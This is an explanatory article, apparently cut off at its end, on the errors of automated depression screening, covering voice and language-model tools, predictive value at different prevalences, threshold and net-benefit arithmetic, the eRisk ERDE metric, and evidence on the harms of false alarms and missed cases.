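# False alarms and missed cases in automated depression screening: who bears each error, and what fairness requires

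## How automated depression screening works and how it errs

Automated depression screening uses software to estimate whether a person may be depressed, so that a clinician can decide who should have a fuller assessment. Depression here means a clinical condition in which low mood or loss of interest lasts for weeks and interferes with ordinary life, usually with other symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness or trouble concentrating. Screening means testing people who have not sought help for the condition. A person who screens positive still needs further assessment before a clinician can diagnose depression.

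Automated screening appeals mainly because clinics do so little screening by hand. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommends screening all adults for depression wherever adequate follow-up is available. Yet by some estimates, screening takes place at under 4% of primary care visits (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals*). Cheap automated screening could close much of that gap, but screening more people would also produce more mistakes. The software flags some people who are well (false positives, or false alarms) and misses some who are ill (false negatives, or missed cases).

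### From a recording to a flag

Researchers have built automated depression screening tools that use social media posts, interview transcripts, voice recordings, video of faces, phone data, medical records or questionnaire answers. The tools work in much the same way whatever the input. Software converts the input into numbers, a model combines the numbers into a score, and the tool flags people as positive if they score above a set threshold.

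Kintsugi Voice is a useful example because Mazur and colleagues, who tested it, published each step. Three of the five authors worked for the tool's maker, Kintsugi, and held equity in it. The team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in a depression questionnaire and then recorded at least 25 seconds of speech in answer to the prompt "How was your day?" Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the team removed ineligible entries and unusable audio.

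In their supplement, Mazur and colleagues describe how the software turned each recording into a list of numbers. Some measure the voice's energy at different frequencies from moment to moment. Others come from data2vec, a general speech model from Meta, and another 512 characterise the speaker's voice as a whole. The software then compressed the list to 1,024 values.

Those values went into a classifier, here a small neural network with four layers. The team trained it on 10,442 recordings, each labeled with whether the person's questionnaire score was 10 or more. Training adjusted the network's internal weights over many passes through the data to bring its output as close as possible to those labels. For a new recording, the network produces a number between 0 and 1.

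The developers set two cut-offs on that number. The tool returned "Signs of Depression Detected" above 0.5631 and "Signs of Depression Not Detected" below 0.4449. It returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" for anyone in between, leaving the decision to a clinician. The network does not determine where the cut-offs go. If a clinic lowers the upper one, the tool flags more depressed people but also more well people, and Mazur and colleagues say the right trade-off depends on the setting.

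Of the 4,456 people whose recordings the team kept out of training, 920 landed in the middle band, and the published error rates exclude them. Based on those rates, the tool flagged roughly 1,660 of the rest. Clinicians would therefore have had to review nearly six in ten people in this sample, including both the flagged and the undecided. The real workload would probably be lighter, because the sample held far more depressed people than a normal clinic would. The study also split all its recordings between training and validation, with no third group. If the team chose the cut-offs by looking at the validation recordings, which seems likely, the published rates somewhat understate the tool's errors.

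A prompted language model skips the training step. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models, among them GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, transcripts of 555 interviews about recent stressful experiences. The interviewers had not asked directly about psychiatric symptoms. Each prompt covered one condition and asked for a short clinical rationale followed by "Yes" or "No". Because this design produces no score, a clinic has no threshold to adjust. The cutoff is implicit in the model, and the wording of the prompt presumably shifts it.

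The rationales give some hint of where it lies. GPT-4.1 Mini tended to answer yes when its rationale mentioned impaired functioning, and no when it mentioned coping, social support or preserved functioning. When the model missed cases of anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, its rationale often listed the symptoms anyway. Zhu and colleagues caution that this pattern in the output text is not direct evidence of how the model reached its answers.

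### What counts as depressed

Developers train and judge a screening tool against a reference label, a record of who is depressed. For Kintsugi Voice the label was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire of nine items about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("Not at all") to 3 ("Nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Mazur and colleagues used that cutoff because it gives the best combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate when the questionnaire itself is checked against diagnosis. It identifies 88% of depressed people and correctly clears 88% of the others.

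The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the ninth item, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Researchers often prefer it when nobody will read the answers soon enough to act on them. The cut-off is also 10.

A cut-off can put two people with almost identical answers in opposite categories. Some of the voice tool's errors involved such borderline scores. The most common PHQ-9 score was 8 among its false alarms and 11 among its missed cases. But the average missed case scored 14.2, well above the cut-off, so borderline scores explain only some of the errors.

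The stricter kind of label is a structured clinical interview, in which a trained interviewer asks a standard set of diagnostic questions. The usual one is the SCID, which follows the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. An interviewer can ask what a person meant, whether the symptoms disrupt work or family life, and whether something else, such as a drug or another illness, explains them, while a questionnaire score is only the sum of the answers. Zhu and colleagues used SCID diagnoses made by clinicians with master's degrees, and 81 of their 555 participants (14.6%) had major depression.

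Interviews are slow and expensive, which is mainly why the voice study could have 14,898 participants and the interview study only 555. For the same reason, Kintsugi Voice, as Mazur and colleagues tested it, learned to predict a questionnaire score. Whether it detects depression is a separate question, and the questionnaire label can be wrong in ways that differ between groups, as a later section discusses.

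### Four outcomes in 100 people

Scaled down to 100 people and rounded, the voice tool's results look like this (the undecided people are left out):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed (PHQ-9 of 10 or more) | 33 true positives | 13 false negatives | 46 |
| Not depressed | 14 false positives | 40 true negatives | 54 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

All the standard measures come from these cells:

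- Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition: 46 of 100, or 46%.
- Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the tool flags: 33 of 46, or 72%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate.
- Specificity is the share of people without depression whom the tool leaves unflagged: 40 of 54, or 74%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people without depression whom the tool flags: 14 of 54, or 26%. It is always 1 minus specificity.
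- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who are depressed: 33 of 47, or 70%.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one row of the table. Positive predictive value describes a column, so it combines both rows and changes with their relative sizes. The study's 46% prevalence is far above the 8.6% that Mazur and colleagues report for major depressive episodes in the United States. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a much smaller share of flagged people would be depressed in an ordinary population, as the next section shows.

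Calibration is a property of the score, before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated when, among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% are depressed, and likewise at every other level. If the tool had given each of the 47 flagged people a risk of 70%, the score would be well calibrated for them, since 33 of the 47 are depressed. An output of 0.6 from Kintsugi Voice should not be read as a 60% chance of depression, because its developers describe the output as a confidence score and trained the network with depressed and non-depressed people given equal total weight.

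### What is in use in 2026, and what is still research

In the most established form of automated screening, which uses no AI, clinics send patients a PHQ-9 electronically before an appointment and software adds up the answers. Sattler (2024) studied such a programme at 33 clinic sites in Northern California and found that moving the questionnaire ahead of the visit greatly increased the number of people who completed it.

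Hispanic and Latino patients had 40% lower odds of completing the form online beforehand rather than in the clinic, and patients on Medicare (the federal insurance mainly for people over 65) had 36% lower odds than the privately insured. These figures cover only the 1,683 patients who reported thoughts of death or self-harm, so they may not hold for other patients. Still, a clinic that relied on the online form alone would miss some people because they would never be scored.

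Voice tools are reaching the market, but their research base is narrower than that might suggest. Canary Speech (2026) announced in June that its voice-analysis product was available for telehealth visits on Zoom. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used data from a large American health organisation to test a model that analysed both what people said and how they sounded. They noted that most earlier studies were small pilots under controlled conditions. Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, describe a field with inconsistent methods, few studies that follow patients over time, and too few patients who do not speak English.

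Phone-based prediction is at an earlier stage of development. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models could predict depressed mood in teenagers within days from their smartphone data. The researchers are still developing the app that would act on those predictions.

People also use general chatbots to screen for depression, though nobody released them as screening tools. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care doctors, that patients increasingly rely on generative AI to assess their symptoms and may mistake the output for professional advice. Nobody sets a threshold for a positive screen in these conversations or counts the errors.

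Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a screening tool depends on what the seller claims, because FDA oversees medical devices and US law counts a product intended for use in diagnosing disease as one. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing for outside advisers, explains that most mental health apps are consumer wellness products that the agency does not review. It reports that FDA had authorized over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health uses.

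That "none" needs qualifying, because the same briefing counts autism among mental illnesses, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article by the maker of a mental health app, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on FDA's list of 4 September 2026. None of the six diagnoses depression. One of them gave no result for 68% of the 425 children in its main study, so its sensitivity of 98% applies only to the remaining third, much as the voice tool's rates leave out the fifth of cases it left undecided. Moen also reports that, under guidance FDA issued in January 2026, software that gives recommendations directly to patients meets the definition of a device. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 entries on the September list and found no generative-AI product for a mental health condition. Neither FDA nor Moen reports an authorized AI tool for detecting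 depression.

Kintsugi tried to become the first. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the company's chief executive, Grace Chang, told the advisers about an upcoming De Novo submission, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. The company's slides for FDA describe a blinded trial against SCID interviews, a tougher test than the PHQ-9 comparison. Chang then announced in an undated notice, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, that the company was shutting down its commercial operations and releasing its core work to the public for anyone to build on.

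The rules for newer tools are still unsettled. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of generative-AI devices and monitor them after sale. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an FDA pilot that lets some of these devices reach patients before authorization, but it is a blog post and therefore thin evidence.

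### Why accuracy hides the harm

Accuracy is the share of all people whom a tool sorts correctly. In the interview study, GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression of the five models, at 86%. But 474 of the 555 participants did not have depression, so a rule that answered "No" every time would have scored 85% while missing all 81 people with depression.

The table of 100 people has the same weakness. The voice tool gets 73 of them right, but so would a tool that caught all 46 depressed people and wrongly flagged 27 well ones, or one that raised no false alarms and missed 27 of the 46. The first tool's errors would harm only people who are well, through worry and an unnecessary assessment, while the second's would harm only people who are ill, who would get no alert.

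A screening tool's errors can also differ by sex. Kintsugi Voice missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women, and it wrongly flagged 16% of men and 31% of women who were well. Its accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. To judge such a tool, a clinic or regulator needs to know whom it misclassifies and whether each person was missed or wrongly flagged.

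## Why most people flagged may not be depressed

A screening tool can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In almost any population a clinic would screen, depressed people are greatly outnumbered by people without depression. If the tool wrongly flags a modest share of people without depression, these false alarms can outnumber the correct flags, even when it catches most depressed people.

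### One hundred adults

Agarwal and Lang (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, work through the arithmetic for the PHQ-9. They wrote the "no" half of a pair of opposing editorials, but the counts hold whichever side one takes. They assume that about 11 of every 100 adults screened have depression. Their figures correspond to a sensitivity and a specificity of about 85%, and 85% of 11 is about 9, while 15% of 89 is about 13:

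| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 9 true positives | 2 missed cases | 11 |
| Not depressed | 13 false positives | 76 true negatives | 89 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The questionnaire classifies 85 of the 100 people correctly, but only 9 of the 22 it flags are depressed, a positive predictive value of 41%. The chance that a person is depressed rises from 11% to 41% if they are flagged and falls below 3% if they are not.

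The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of everyone screened who are depressed and flagged, and the bottom line is the share who are flagged for any reason. With sensitivity and specificity both held at 85%, prevalence alone moves the result a long way (the counts are rounded and the percentages are not):

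| Depressed people per 100 | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 39 | 8 | 83% |
| 15 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| 11 | 9 | 13 | 41% |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 10% |

The break-even point for this test is a prevalence of 15%. Below that, most of the people it flags are not depressed.

The 5% row is arguably the most relevant for a clinic, because a patient whose doctor already knows about the illness gains little from a flag. *Universal Depression Screening in Primary Care* (Shaughnessy, 2022) summarises a review by Thombs and colleagues that assumed 5% of primary care patients have undiagnosed depression at any visit. Of 100 primary care patients, 18 would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and only 4 of those 18 would be depressed, so 77% of the positive results would be false.

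For half of the flagged people to be depressed at 5% prevalence, a test that still caught 85% of cases would need a specificity of about 95.5%, which means cutting the false-positive rate from 15% to 4.5%. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more depressed people.

### Why precision looks better in research samples

Kintsugi Voice had a precision of 70% in a sample where 46% of people counted as depressed. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 8.6% of people were depressed, the tool would flag about 30 people in every 100, and about 6 of them would be depressed. Precision would drop to 21% solely because depression is less common in that population. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores the undecided band and mixes two definitions of depression (a questionnaire score for the tool, major depressive episodes for the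 8.6%).

Researchers often set the prevalence of depression in their samples without intending it to match that of any clinic. One example is the data for eRisk, a yearly competition to detect depression and other risks early from people's online posts. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025), a review of 310 papers, lists the eRisk data among the most used in the field. Losada and Crestani built the original collection, described in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (2016), by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and checking each one by hand. This gave them 137 depressed users. They then added 755 controls, mostly random Reddit users, so the 15% prevalence reflects how many controls they gathered.

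The 2025 competition had 102 depressed users and 807 controls, so 11% of users were depressed. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry, from a team called HIT-SCIR, had a precision of 77% and caught 94% of the depressed users. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29 of the 807 controls, a false-positive rate under 4%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 58% if 5% of users were depressed, and about 35% if 2% were.

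When researchers have chosen the mix of cases and controls, the standard remedy is to weight the people in the sample so that they represent the population they came from. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for this in medical studies that include only a limited number of controls for each patient. For a screening tool, the equivalent is to report precision at the prevalence expected in use.

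Reweighting is only a partial correction, because selection can also change sensitivity and specificity. The depressed users in eRisk had all publicly announced a diagnosis, whereas screening is supposed to find undiagnosed people. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2018) point out in *Overview of eRisk 2018* that most controls never discuss depression, which makes them easy to rule out. The organisers did include some harder controls, such as people who post about a depressed relative, and systems can still mistake such users for depressed ones. In *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, Chiu (2026) found nine control users in a validation set whom every version of the system scored above 0.97. They wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes, and no practical threshold on that score would have excluded them without also missing most of the depressed users.

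### Where the threshold should go

Whether 13 false alarms are too many for 9 detected cases depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a tool estimates that someone has a probability p of being depressed. Let C_FP be the harm of a false alarm, and C_FN the harm of missing a case compared with catching it.

- Flagging the person does harm only if they are well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
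- Leaving them unflagged does harm only if they are depressed, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

Flagging is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. Rearranged, that gives the rule: flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of predicting whichever category has the lowest expected harm. With two categories, depressed or not, this means flagging people whose probability of depression is above a threshold that depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A ratio of four gives 20%, a ratio of nineteen gives 5%, and equal harms give 50%.

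At a threshold of 10%, the tool should flag a person who is nine times as likely to be well as to be depressed. If most of the people flagged are not depressed, that is the intended result of the rule and not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

The rule requires a calibrated score, because otherwise a threshold of 10% may not correspond to a 10% chance of depression. C_FN also can't exceed the benefit of being flagged. If a flagged patient gets no useful care, missing that patient does little harm, and the right threshold is much higher.

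### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same reasoning to judge a whole screening programme. For n people screened and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor is the price of a false alarm. Since t is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), t/(1 − t) works out as C_FP / C_FN, so at a threshold of 10% each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a detected case. Screening nobody scores zero. The highest possible score equals the prevalence, which is 0.11 for the 100 adults.

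At t = 10%, the PHQ-9's net benefit in those 100 adults is 0.09 − 0.13 × 1/9, or about 0.076. That is as good as finding 7.6 depressed people per 100 with no false alarms. At t = 50%, it is 0.09 − 0.13, or −0.04, which is worse than screening nobody. Both calculations use the same questionnaire and patients, and differ only in how bad they assume a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Screening nobody is one obvious alternative, and sending everyone for assessment is the other. The comparison looks like this:

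| Threshold | False alarms judged as bad as one missed case | Net benefit of the PHQ-9 | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.058 | −0.113 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.040 | −0.780 |

A decision curve plots these columns across a range of thresholds. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* credits the method to Vickers and colleagues in 2006, and reports more than 3,400 search results for it in the medical database PubMed for 2022. Its main attraction is that nobody has to choose a single threshold. For the 100 adults, the PHQ-9 does better than screening nobody or assessing everyone as long as a missed case is considered as bad as between about 1.4 (13/9) and 38 (76/2) false alarms. Someone who puts the figure lower should screen nobody, and someone who puts it higher should assess everyone.

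That range is wide enough for people with different values to agree on screening, provided that detection helps. But the range shifts as prevalence falls. In the population with 5% undiagnosed depression, screening produces 4 true positives and 14 false ones, so it is justified only if a missed case is at least 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For the voice tool at 8.6% prevalence, a missed case must be about four times as bad.

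Most evaluations skip this exercise. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) argues that in many applications, including health care, the right threshold is uncertain, yet evaluators treat it as fixed and known. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, so there may be no single right one even within a clinic.

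### How a benchmark sets a price

Any single score that ranks screening tools has to put some price on each error. In the eRisk competition that price is explicit. Teams receive each user's posts in the order they were written, and after each instalment they either raise an alert, which is final, or wait for more. Losada and Crestani proposed a measure for this called ERDE, the early risk detection error. It assigns a cost to each user and averages the costs, so lower is better:

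- A false alarm costs c_fp.
- A missed case costs c_fn.
- A correct alert costs c_tp multiplied by a lateness factor between 0 and 1.
- A well user whom the system leaves alone costs nothing.

The lateness factor is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where k is the number of posts the system read before its alert and o is a number the organisers pick, usually 5 or 50. In ERDE50, where o is 50, an alert after 40 posts gets almost no penalty, one after 50 posts gets half the penalty for a missed case, and one after 60 gets practically the full penalty.

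Losada and Crestani wrote that the penalty for each error should depend on its consequences. They also noted that because well users greatly outnumber depressed ones, a system that never raised an alert could score well unless missed cases were penalized far more heavily than false alarms. They suggested fixing c_fn, the penalty for a missed case, at 1 and setting c_fp, the penalty for a false alarm, to the share of depressed users in the data. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2017), in *eRISK 2017*, did that for the first competition, where 52 of the 401 test users were depressed, so c_fp was 0.1296. They set c_tp, the penalty for a late detection, to 1, reasoning that a late detection can be as bad as none.

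With those weights, a missed case counts as much as 7.7 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of 11.5% on a calibrated score. Many clinicians might find that reasonable, but the ratio comes from the proportion of cases to controls in the data. If the organisers had collected twice as many controls, the weight of a false alarm would have fallen to about 0.07, even though each false alarm would have hurt the person just as much.

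The constant has not always matched the share of depressed users, which was its original rationale. The organisers kept 0.1296 in 2018, when only 79 of the 820 test users were depressed, though they noted that a mental health agency could set the penalties to suit the consequences. The scores in the 2025 overview are consistent with a penalty of about 0.11, the share of depressed users that year, but Chiu, who took part in 2026, gives 0.1296 again.

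These penalties affect which systems look good. In 2025, Capy-team flagged essentially every user and got an ERDE50 of 0.10. Another entry caught 1% of the depressed users, flagged almost nobody else, and got 0.11. The scores are close because, when c_fp equals the prevalence, flagging nobody scores exactly the prevalence and flagging everyone scores slightly less. Neither system would be useful to a clinic, and the best entries scored 0.03.

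Chiu's comparison of the ten teams that processed all the data shows the effect among serious systems in 2026. DeepCare had by far the highest precision, with 95% of its flagged users depressed. Its other scores imply that it caught only about 57% of the depressed users, and its ERDE50 of 0.09 was the joint worst of the ten. HUTECH-NLP had a precision of 77% and caught about 71% of the depressed users, and its ERDE50 of 0.05 was the joint best. Both teams' typical alert came within five posts, so lateness does not explain the gap in ERDE50. Someone more worried about false alarms than the eRisk organisers are would rank DeepCare above HUTECH-NLP.

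The organisers, Parapar and colleagues, list several faults in ERDE, including that its lateness penalty rises too abruptly and that its scores are hard to interpret, and they report other measures alongside it. One is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. F1 separates the two useless systems of 2025 more clearly, scoring them 0.20 and 0.02, but it also gives each kind of error a built-in weight, which is harder to see than in ERDE.

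### Thresholds that nobody chose

Outside competitions, the relative weight given to missed cases and false alarms often comes from a software setting. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, flag at a probability of 0.5 by default, which the documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 treats missing a depressed person as no worse than flagging someone who is not depressed.

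Even that reading fails if the developers weighted the training data. Chiu's classifier counted each depressed user 7.9 times because there were 7.9 times as many controls. On a score trained that way, 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 1/(1 + 7.9), or 11%, if the model fits the data well. So a cut-off of 0.5 can imply that a missed case is as bad as one false alarm or as bad as eight, depending on the weighting. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then applying the costs openly to the resulting probabilities.

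Rice, Levis and colleagues (2019) found that the PHQ-9's usual cut-off gives the highest combined sensitivity and specificity. Adding those two rates gives the depressed group and the well group equal weight, however different their sizes. At 11% prevalence, this means counting one missed case as equal to about eight false alarms (89/11), and at 5%, to nineteen. A clinic that adopts the standard cut-off therefore accepts a ratio that depends on how common depression is among its patients.

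Choosing a threshold means deciding how much harm to well people is acceptable to spare depressed ones, and keeping the default of 0.5 is also such a choice. On the PHQ-9 result alone, each of the 22 adults it flagged has a 41% chance of being depressed. A tool that gave them that probability and kept the default would flag none of them, and all 11 depressed people would go without an alert.

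## What a false alarm and a missed case cost, and who pays

A clinic needs to know what each error does to people to choose a sensible threshold. Researchers have measured some of the consequences, but nearly always for questionnaires rather than AI tools. Most of their findings should carry over, since clinicians have much the same options whichever tool flags a patient. The main doubt is whether clinicians trust an AI tool's flag more than a questionnaire score, which would make the AI tool's false alarms harder to correct.

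### After a false alarm

A wrongly flagged patient needs an assessment, which takes up part of a visit or requires another one. This takes the patient's time and sometimes money. In the United States, most private insurers must cover depression screening at no charge because the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends it, but the patient may still be billed for the assessment that follows. If the clinician recognises the mistake, the burden on the patient mostly ends there. If not, the patient may leave with a diagnosis on their record, a prescription, or both.

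The best figures on how often that happens come from DISCOVER, a German trial of online screening. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling people their result gets them into care. The researchers screened 4,878 adults with an online PHQ-9 and kept the 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis or treatment. A computer randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw only a thank-you note. The other two could read feedback that reported "significant depressive symptoms", advised them to see a health professional and described available treatments. This feedback was a standard text for one group and was tailored to each person's answers for the other.

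Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, then searched the results for harm. Interviewers had phoned participants a few days after the screening to conduct a structured clinical interview. They reached 820 of the 948 people in the harms analysis, and 306 of those (37%) did not have major depression. Six months later the team asked whether a health professional had diagnosed depression or burnout, and whether the person had started psychotherapy or medication. The counts for the 306 wrongly flagged people look like this:

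| | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without major depression | 109 | 102 | 95 |
| Received a diagnosis within six months | 10 or 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Started treatment within six months | 24 | 19 | 21 |

About one in nine of the wrongly flagged people received a diagnosis, and about one in five started treatment. Sikorski and colleagues report lower rates (under 5% and under 9%) because they divide by everyone interviewed, including people who were depressed. Some of this care was probably justified, because burnout counted as a diagnosis, some people may have needed treatment for anxiety, and others may have become depressed during the six months.

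The rates hardly differed between the groups, so many of these people would have received a diagnosis or treatment without any feedback. But the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Diagnoses were 1.30 times as common after standard feedback as after none, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.59 to 2.86, which includes both a 40% fall and almost a tripling. A tool that sends its flags to the doctor could also lead to more prescriptions, but DISCOVER didn't test this because its feedback went only to patients.

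Thombs, Markham and colleagues (2023), in *Screening for depression and anxiety in general practice*, expect screening to increase prescribing. General practitioners mostly treat mental health problems with drugs, and the PHQ-9's instructions propose treatment based on the score alone. People stay on antidepressants for a median of more than two years in the UK and five in the US, and stopping can cause severe, long-lasting symptoms. These figures describe antidepressant users in general, so any estimate of how many wrongly flagged patients would join them is a prediction.

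The risk to each patient who takes antidepressants needlessly is small but serious. USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) reports that 0.7% of adults on newer antidepressants attempted suicide, against 0.3% of those on placebo. Screening 10,000 adults with the PHQ-9 would produce about 1,300 false alarms. If doctors put a tenth of those people on an antidepressant, there would be about one extra suicide attempt for every 20,000 adults screened. This estimate is rough because people without depression may respond to the drugs differently from the people studied.

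A positive result can itself upset people. Sikorski and colleagues cite interview studies in which some participants said online screening results had shocked, discouraged or worried them. In DISCOVER, feedback made no measurable difference to depression scores or to people's worry about their symptoms, but it may have affected suicidal thoughts. One month after screening, thoughts of death or self-harm had become more frequent for 12.3% of people who got standard feedback, 8.1% who got tailored feedback and 6.4% who got none. That is about one extra person in 17 with standard feedback than with none.

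By six months that gap had almost closed, and it may have been chance. The team made 16 comparisons without correcting for their number. If there were no real differences, 16 independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time. Sikorski and colleagues also can't explain why standard feedback would do harm when tailored feedback did not, since people used the two in much the same way. Still, suicidal thoughts are serious enough that developers should check for this effect before sending automated results to people who are alone at a screen.

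DISCOVER could not detect any harm from the questions themselves, because all three groups answered them. *Effect of depression screening on future depressive symptoms* (Mouatt, Stanton and colleagues, 2026) found that among people with persistent pain, those screened for depression improved less in mood over six months. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for referral to psychological care. This association could reflect differences between the people clinics screened and those they did not.

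Stigma is harder to quantify. Experts often cite it as a harm, but the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care reports in *Depression in Adults (update)*, a summary for clinicians, that none of the trials it relied on measured stigma, false positives or overtreatment.

False alarms take up clinic staff time, and other patients are worse off if that time comes out of their care. Agarwal and Lang argue that even a short questionnaire can use up several minutes of a 15-minute visit, and that following up false alarms takes time from people with established mental illness or urgent problems. Automated tools can save the time spent on asking and scoring, but not the time spent on follow-up. If a practice screened 2,000 adults with a tool that errs as often as the PHQ-9, about 260 of them would be wrongly flagged. Assessing them for half an hour each would take 130 hours, or more than three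 working weeks for one clinician. How much worse off other patients would be is still a matter of argument.

Kreis, König and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, added up the cost of six months of health care and lost work for each participant in DISCOVER. The average was €4,636 without feedback, €5,008 with standard feedback and €4,039 with tailored feedback. Costs varied so widely between participants that these differences could easily be due to chance.

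### After a missed case

A missed patient loses any benefit treatment would have brought. According to the USPSTF, psychotherapy improves depression in primary care patients by about 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average treated patient ahead of about 66% of untreated ones. Fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, improves depression by 0.23 standard deviations more than placebo after about eight weeks. These gains may be smaller for people whom only screening would find. Stevermer and Cronk (2026), who wrote the "yes" editorial paired with Agarwal and Lang's "no", acknowledge that most treatment studies were not limited to such people, whose depression may differ in severity.

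Some missed patients recover without treatment. Six months after the DISCOVER screening, 42% of all participants scored below 10 on the PHQ-9, although feedback made no significant difference. But 27% still scored 15 or more, which counts as at least moderately severe. Untreated depression can interfere with daily life and is associated with higher rates of heart disease and death. It can also harm other people. The USPSTF reports that depression in pregnancy raises the risk of preterm birth and low birth weight, and that depression after birth can disrupt bonding between parent and infant.

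Most of this harm comes from the illness, and screening is only one chance to prevent it. Doctors miss many cases without a tool. The USPSTF estimates that they identify about half of patients with major depression, and according to the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline, up to 60% go unrecognised or misidentified in primary care. A patient whom the tool misses is therefore usually no worse off than if the clinic had never screened.

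The exception is false reassurance. Someone who reads a result such as Kintsugi Voice's "Signs of Depression Not Detected" may decide against seeking help, and a doctor who sees it may stop asking about depression. This harm is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it. DISCOVER randomized only people who screened positive, so its results don't cover depressed people who scored below 10.

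Suicide is the most serious risk of a missed case. The USPSTF reports that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the year before, while only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the last month of life. Those figures suggest that clinics miss many chances to help, but they don't show how many deaths flagging patients would prevent. The USPSTF judged the evidence on screening for suicide risk insufficient to recommend for or against it.

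Whether a flag helps or harms someone also depends on the response to it. One trial involved 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's question on death and self-harm suggested a raised risk of suicide. A care management programme made no difference to suicide attempts, and a low-intensity online course in coping skills increased them by about 29% compared with usual care. These people had been correctly identified as being at risk, but one of the responses appears to have caused harm.

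### Whether a missed case is worse

Many developers assume that missed cases are the worse error. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022) give a clear reason in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, where they chose to compare groups by sensitivity in risk models for primary care. They argue that a wrongly flagged patient still receives clinical care, and that the clinician can use other symptoms and information to correct the error. A missed patient may go without treatment and get worse.

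This is a good argument for a clinic with prompt, affordable and careful follow-up. A false alarm there leads only to a conversation, while a missed case may lead to months of illness, so accepting nine false alarms to avoid one missed case seems reasonable. The argument weakens when follow-up is slow, unaffordable or careless, and each of these weakens it in a different way.

If flagged people don't reach a clinician, nobody corrects the false alarms or treats the detected cases. DISCOVER came close to this. Of the people offered feedback, 95% opened it and a third clicked at least one link or pop-up, yet feedback did not lead more of them into care. Missing a depressed person in that setting therefore does little harm.

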